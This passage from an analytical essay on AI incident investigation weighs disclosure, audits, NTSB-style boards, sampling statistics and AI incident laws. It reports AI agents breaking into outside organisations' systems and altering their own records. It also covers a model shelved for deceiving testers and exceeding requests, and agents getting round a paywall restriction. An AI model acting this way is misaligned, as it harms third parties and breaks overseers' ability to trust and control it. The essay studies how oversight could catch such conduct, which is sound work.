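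A wrong setting may be only part of the explanation, though. The UK AI Security Institute admitted that some of its prompts had made it look impossible to succeed within the rules, but Lemieux and Abouzeid note that some agents with correct prompts behaved the same way. Anthropic also tested other models in recreated versions of its incidents. Newer models acted harmfully in about 30 per cent of runs, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. If the faulty setup had explained everything, the rates should have been similar.

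The attribution problem is weaker for AI companies because they have transcripts and can rerun events, whereas an air force can't repeat a bombing with a different pilot to see whether the same people die. The problem remains serious when the company blames users. Somebody who asks Grok to undress a stranger in a photo is misusing it, but the stranger is harmed however the company classifies the case. If a company excludes misuse from its incident count, it can lower the total without disputing that any of the events happened.

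### Lawsuits, revenue and loyalty

Ezell and colleagues write that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings. An AI company that records that its chatbot contributed to a suicide creates evidence that the family's lawyers could use. The American military has much less to fear from the relatives of people it kills abroad. Legal action can also help reveal the truth, because courts can order companies to hand over documents, and Cruise received a criminal fine for a false crash report. The risk of being sued may therefore discourage companies from recording the causes of harm more than it discourages them from fixing faults.

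Companies can commission an investigation without leaving outsiders anything to read. According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker article, an independent investigation into the allegations behind the attempted removal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, produced no written report. That investigation concerned a person's conduct, not harm by an AI system, but a company could handle an AI incident the same way. Reporters obtained the military's casualty files through a freedom of information law that doesn't cover private companies.

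The best evidence that a company can put an internal finding ahead of its commercial interests is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, but confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved it. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what people had asked for without checking back. Delay was probably expensive. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, explains that the model promised a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, particularly at handling tasks without human help.

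Still, shelving a model is easier than admitting harm that has already happened. Nobody outside OpenAI could claim damages for a product it had not sold, and the decision made the company look careful. Bad test results also don't always stop a launch. Earlier the same month, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra despite finding that its reasoning was harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman note that the disclosure attracted significant scrutiny and conclude that reputational pressure may not be enough by itself. A model that is harder to monitor is less alarming than one that deceives its testers, so releasing the first and shelving the second may have been consistent.

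David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned within a week of the cancellation. He had worked on the reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI relied on trial and error, that this approach guarantees occasional failures, and that these failures were growing as its systems became more capable. He wanted AI companies to copy the slow planning and layers of backup of nuclear power plants.

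According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures are sensible, but most concern the technology, while Robinson's main complaint was about how fast people had to work.

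Loyalty and fear can keep other employees quiet, as they can in the military. In one survey, many American troops said they wouldn't report a member of their unit for harming a civilian. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on risks, and that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. One former employee's account from 2024 can't establish how the company handles incidents now. Robinson's departure also shows that AI staff can make their criticisms public quickly, at least if they are willing to give up their jobs.

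AI companies have the same incentive problem. Robinson said that OpenAI was failing to take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next", though he called his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. The problem he described resembles the military's neglect of civilian harm more than an effort to hide findings. A company in that position could publish everything it knew about an incident and still undercount the harm, because its staff had moved on to the next model before they finished investigating.

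## What would make a company's own investigation believable?

An AI company can make its findings easier to believe by letting outsiders check its work, but the checks that outsiders have most reason to trust also take the most control away from the company. The six arrangements below are listed from weakest to strongest. The middle column refers to the four counting steps: learning of an incident, reviewing it, accepting responsibility and recording the victims.

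| Arrangement | Step it mainly repairs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The company publishes how it searched and what it left out | Learning of incidents | Attackers and lawyers can read it too |
| The company preserves the evidence | Reviewing incidents | Storage, and users' privacy |
| An outside body takes allegations from the public | Learning of incidents, recording victims | Staff time spent on false or vague reports |
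| Independent experts recheck the work | Reviewing incidents, accepting responsibility | Scarce expertise, and access to secrets |
| An outsider leads the investigation | Accepting responsibility | The company loses control of the questions and the timing |
| A public body investigates with legal powers | All four | Public money, delay and perhaps less openness |

The stronger arrangements depend on the weaker ones, because even an investigator with a court order can't read a transcript that the company has already deleted.

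### Showing the search and keeping the evidence

Anthropic's first search showed that the number of records a company examined means little unless readers know how it chose them. The September account of the wider search was more useful. Anthropic said it had included every transcript from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with training logs and "many" evaluations unrelated to hacking. But the list ends with "and more", so readers can't tell whether the search covered, for example, customers' use of Claude. A better account would include the total number of runs in the period, the teams and contractors whose runs the search left out, and how severe an incident had to be for the company to count it.

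Publishing this much can hurt others besides the company. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases than the four break-ins, in which Claude, for example, submitted a sensitive form on a real website or got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House, but it withheld the organisations' names and some of the detail, partly because the organisations had asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but withholding this information leaves outsiders unable to check Anthropic's judgement that the cases had minimal real-world impact. A company in this position can still publish the number of cases it is withholding and let an outside reviewer read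 the full versions.

Preserving evidence reduces users' privacy somewhat, but a company doesn't have to show everything it keeps. Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in every incident report from more sensitive material that a company should store but hand over only when an investigator asks. The company could also give an outside body a daily cryptographic fingerprint of its logs, a short code that changes if anybody alters the files. The outside body would learn nothing about users, but an investigator could later check whether anyone had edited those logs since. The fingerprint would not show whether the logs were complete when it was made.

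### Somewhere else to complain

When a company collects complaints through its own form, it decides which ones are recorded. If an outside body receives and numbers each complaint first, the company can still reject it, but a record of it will remain. This matters most for injuries, which often leave no trace in a transcript.

The people who notice an injury may have no connection with the company. Wei and Heim describe how American authorities learn about pesticide harm from farm workers, doctors, hospitals, laboratories and poison control centres. A similar network for chatbots could include psychiatric wards, where staff might hear about a patient's conversations with ChatGPT long before OpenAI did. Someone would have to ask for the account name and approximate date, with the patient's consent, or the company could not find the conversation.

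In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) recommend combining mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from people and groups outside the mandate, and reports from the public. They looked at healthcare, where voluntary reporting had missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a national hub that would collect hazards as well as incidents, as the OECD's monitor does. A broad hub would catch more warnings, but it would need enough staff to avoid the backlog that the coalition's three-person cell faced in Iraq and Syria.

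### What a recheck can rule out

Suppose that a company scans 141,006 transcripts, as many as Anthropic did at first, keeps a few for investigation and screens out the rest. An independent reviewer then reads 3,000 of the rejected transcripts, chosen at random, and finds no incident. If one in every 1,000 had contained an incident, the chance of finding none would have been 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, or about 5 per cent. The reviewer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about one in 1,000. Statisticians use a convenient shortcut for samples that turn up nothing:

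**Upper limit on the rate of missed incidents ≈ 3 ÷ number of transcripts read**

Here the limit is 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1 per cent. In a pool of 141,006 transcripts, that allows up to about 141 missed incidents. The true number may well be zero, but the audit can't show that. If the reviewer recognised only half of the incidents, the limit would double to 0.2 per cent, or about 282 incidents.

Reading more transcripts helps, but slowly. To rule out ten or more missed incidents with the same confidence, the reviewer would need to read about 36,500 transcripts, more than a quarter of the pool. Ruling out even one would take about 134,000. It is better to focus on the transcripts most likely to contain an incident. If only 5,000 of the runs had internet access, and an agent needs it to attack an outside company, then reading 3,000 of those 5,000 would be enough to rule out four or more missed attacks.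 This works only if the company is right about which runs had access, and Anthropic's first search got that wrong.

A sample can't reveal an incident outside the pool it was drawn from. Anthropic's fourth incident was not in the pool of 141,006, so a reviewer could have read the entire pool without a mistake and still missed it. To test whether the pool is complete, a reviewer needs a list that the company didn't use to build it, such as a contractor's record of the tests it hosted or the bills for computing time. The reviewer could pick 100 runs at random from that list and look for each one in the pool. If ten were missing, the company would have left out roughly a tenth of the runs on the list. This check still can't find a user whose injury never appeared in any log.

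Two separate searches can give a rough idea of how many incidents both have missed. Suppose one team finds 8 incidents, another finds 10, and 5 are on both lists. Capture-recapture, the method for estimating deaths missing from two lists, gives:

**8 × 10 ÷ 5 = 16**

The teams have found 13 different incidents between them, so about three are probably still missing. This estimate is fragile because the numbers are so small. If the teams had found four incidents in common instead of five, the estimated total would have been 20 instead of 16. The estimate will also be too low if both teams use the same AI model to read the transcripts.

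Anthropic's earlier searches and its wider scan found the same four incidents. The formula for estimating a total from two overlapping searches would therefore give 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 4, implying that none were missed. That result would be falsely reassuring because the formula assumes the searches were independent, and they were not. A second team that hadn't seen the first team's results would provide a fairer test.

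An audit can also establish less when the auditor has to take the company's word for more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, while at the highest they can rule out significant deception. The paper describes level 1 as the peak of current practice in AI and recommends level 2, in which auditors see more private information and examine the whole company, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It says levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. An audit today could therefore catch carelessness, but it probably couldn't prove that a company hadn't deliberately hidden a damaging transcript.

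### Borrowing the manufacturer's engineers

Outsiders can lead an investigation without knowing as much about the technology as the company does. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated American plane crashes this way for decades, using what it calls the party system. NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* describes the system. The board invites organisations with useful expertise, such as the airline, the engine manufacturer and the pilots' union, to help collect the facts. Their experts join groups on subjects like maintenance records or aircraft performance, each led by an NTSB investigator. The parties' lawyers and press officers can't attend the progress meetings.

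Companies help gather the facts, but only the NTSB analyses them, determines the probable cause and issues safety recommendations. Its five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, vote on the result. Parties can't publish information from the investigation until the board releases it. For example, an airline may tell reporters when it last inspected the aircraft, but not that the aircraft had no relevant maintenance problems, because that judgement is the board's to make.

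After the attack on Hugging Face, a party system would have let OpenAI's engineers and Hugging Face's staff reconstruct the agents' actions together. The board would have chosen the dates and the questions, so it could have asked why OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July. The terms of METR and Redwood's visit did not allow that question. OpenAI could have publicly disclosed when it shut the test down, but not that its models had been "hyperfocused" on solving it. In Anthropic's case, the board could have rejected the company's first explanation before anyone published it.

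Silence during an investigation can delay other companies' responses, however. Anthropic began its own search two days after OpenAI's admission, and barring OpenAI from speaking publicly could have delayed that search. NTSB investigations often last a year or more, by which time an AI company may have replaced the model twice. A board for AI would need to issue early warnings within days, even if its conclusions about the cause took much longer.

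The research organisation RAND reviewed the NTSB at the board's request and criticised the party system in its report, *Safety in the Skies* (2000). RAND pointed out that the companies most able to help with an investigation are often the ones that victims' families will sue. A manufacturer's engineer can therefore steer a group towards a finding of pilot error without saying anything false, by being more helpful about some questions than others. RAND considered the system potentially unreliable for complex accidents and wanted the board to make more use of independent experts, such as those at universities and government laboratories.

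This criticism applies more strongly to AI. An NTSB investigator can examine an engine without the manufacturer, but only the developer has a model's training records, and few people outside the leading companies have trained a model of similar size. Engineers from a rival developer could help, but they would have their own reasons to blame the model. The board could ask OpenAI's staff to explain the records and then have outside researchers rerun the important experiments, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Mythos 5.

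### What the law requires in December 2026

The main AI incident laws in America and Europe require companies to report some incidents to the authorities but leave most of the investigating to the companies.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Who investigates first | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Developers of the largest models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
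| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers, to a new state office | 72 hours | The developer | An annual report by that office |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The company that provides the system, to national authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The provider | No duty to publish individual reports |
| EU AI Act, the most powerful general-purpose models, in force | The model's developer, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | The developer | No duty to publish individual reports |

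California's law covers only four kinds of "critical safety incident", according to Sidhu and colleagues: harm from a catastrophic risk, unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) that leads to death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer can meet the 24-hour deadline by reporting to any appropriate authority. New York has adopted the same definition of an incident. An earlier version of New York's law would have required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

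Nobody is known to have been physically hurt in the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, so the deception clause is the only part of California's SB 53 likely to apply. It might cover OpenAI's agents, some of which altered their own records, if this made a catastrophe materially more likely. Anthropic says Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions, so Claude's four break-ins probably fell outside SB 53. Anthropic could then have not reported them to the state without breaking that law.

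The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader in that it includes death or serious harm to health that an AI system causes indirectly, which could cover a suicide to which a chatbot contributed. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to investigate serious incidents, and to inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later investigation of the cause. But an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

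The EU's code of practice gives the details for the most powerful general-purpose models, and companies can sign it to help show that they are obeying the Act. Signatories have between two and 15 days to send a first report, depending on the harm, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. They must then send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Ezell and colleagues noted that the code's third draft asked companies for the chain of events and an analysis of root causes, but that the EU had not explained how to do the analysis or what evidence to use. Companies could therefore meet the same deadline with explanations of very different quality.

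None of these laws requires a company to publish its investigation. The August report on Hugging Face and Anthropic's September report gave the public much more information than it would have received under any of the laws.

### Bills before Congress

Several American bills would go further. In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require independent audits of large AI developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill takes up part of their earlier draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Under that draft, Cybersecurity Dive reports, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization". A federal centre for AI standards would certify these auditors, who would check whether developers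 had met the transparency requirements. A company could pass by publishing every required document and still overlook an incident in its logs. Auditors would be more useful if the law also required them to look for missed incidents.

Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) describes a bill that would also make companies report incidents and preserve forensic records for investigators. This would improve the records needed to count incidents. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* aims to improve how the government tracks security and safety incidents involving AI.

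*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the closest proposal to an NTSB for AI, which came in November amid a series of technology outages. The board's value would depend heavily on whether it could demand evidence. The United States had a Cyber Safety Review Board without that power, and some of its members worked in the technology industry. It still published a scathing report in 2024 on how hackers had broken into Microsoft's email service, but the government dismissed its members the following January. A board created by Congress would be harder to abolish.

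By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits. In a letter that month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and dozens of others asked the Senate to make independent audits mandatory, arguing that voluntary audits cover only what companies allow. The signatories also asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal standards.

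### Trade secrets

Companies object that outside investigators could leak valuable information about how they build their models. Brundage and colleagues reply that businesses already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their systems. An AI company could let a few members of an audit team come to its premises to read its most sensitive files, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Its board and regulators would receive the full report, and the public would receive a redacted one.

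Redactions would protect the secrets, but readers would still have to trust whoever made them, as they do with METR's assessment of research at Anthropic. An investigator could reduce the problem by keeping the final say over the conclusions and a public description of what the company took out. A regulator could settle disagreements about redactions. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise files that are too sensitive to share. This seems less promising for incidents, given how often AI readers have misunderstood transcripts.

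### Would companies stop looking?

A more serious objection is that tougher rules could discourage companies from finding or admitting harm. Suppose two developers each had ten incidents. One searches carefully and reports eight, while the other barely looks and reports one. If the government fines them for each reported incident, the careful company pays eight times as much.

Companies also have reason to hide what they have already found. Suppose that admitting an incident costs a company $5 million in legal fees and lost sales, and that outsiders would discover a hidden one 10 per cent of the time. If the company then had to pay both the $5 million and a fine, the fine would have to exceed $45 million before honesty was cheaper:

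**0.1 × ($5 million + $45 million) = $5 million**

California can fine a large developer at most $1 million for each violation of SB 53. But if audits and preserved records raised the chance of discovering a violation to 90 per cent, a fine of about $560,000 would be enough to deter it. Better detection would do more than a modest increase in fines. Companies sometimes disclose incidents without such pressure, as Anthropic did, but a regulator can't count on it.

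Aviation deals with part of this conflict by having separate organisations learn from mistakes and punish them. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems try to do both, because people who expect a fine are less likely to report voluntarily. Pilots and other aviation workers can report safety problems to a system run by NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. The system keeps their identities secret, and they get some protection from penalties. The NTSB can't fine anybody, and American law keeps its findings on cause out of lawsuits for damages.

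A reporting system for AI incidents could follow the same division. It would protect engineers who report near misses in good faith, and a company would face no extra penalty for an incident it found and reported promptly. Deleting the transcripts or lying to the investigator would still bring a heavy fine. Victims should keep the right to sue and to use the underlying evidence, since a company could otherwise escape liability by reporting its own harms.

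### Scarce experts and captured auditors

Few people can investigate a large AI incident well, and most of them could earn more at the companies they would be investigating. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors at different levels and letting several organisations pool their specialists. The party system would also help, because a board could use the company's engineers to establish the facts and save its own experts for the analysis. Not every incident needs a full investigation, so a public body could investigate the most serious ones itself and have auditors recheck a random selection of the rest. A company could then never be sure which of its findings the auditors would test.

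Scarcity makes capture more likely, in which auditors start to serve the companies they are supposed to check. An auditor that depends on one developer for most of its income, or for access to the next incident, has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, and would impose a waiting period on people moving between auditors and developers in either direction. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want a body to oversee auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, modelled on the one Congress created for accountants in 2002 after a series of corporate scandals.

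Some of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that test AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so they could benefit from more demand for audits. But the safeguards they propose would limit their own freedom, which makes the proposal look less self-interested. The hardest problem is how to pay auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. One simple option would be for all large developers to pay into a common fund and for a public body to choose the auditor for each case.

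The public body could be captured as well. Wei and Heim warn that regulators may avoid asking for incident reports that would make them look bad, and suggest that an agency with no regulatory role is less exposed to this pressure. An agency that had approved a model would have a reason not to find that it had hurt someone. In aviation, the NTSB avoids the worst of this problem because a different agency certifies the aircraft.
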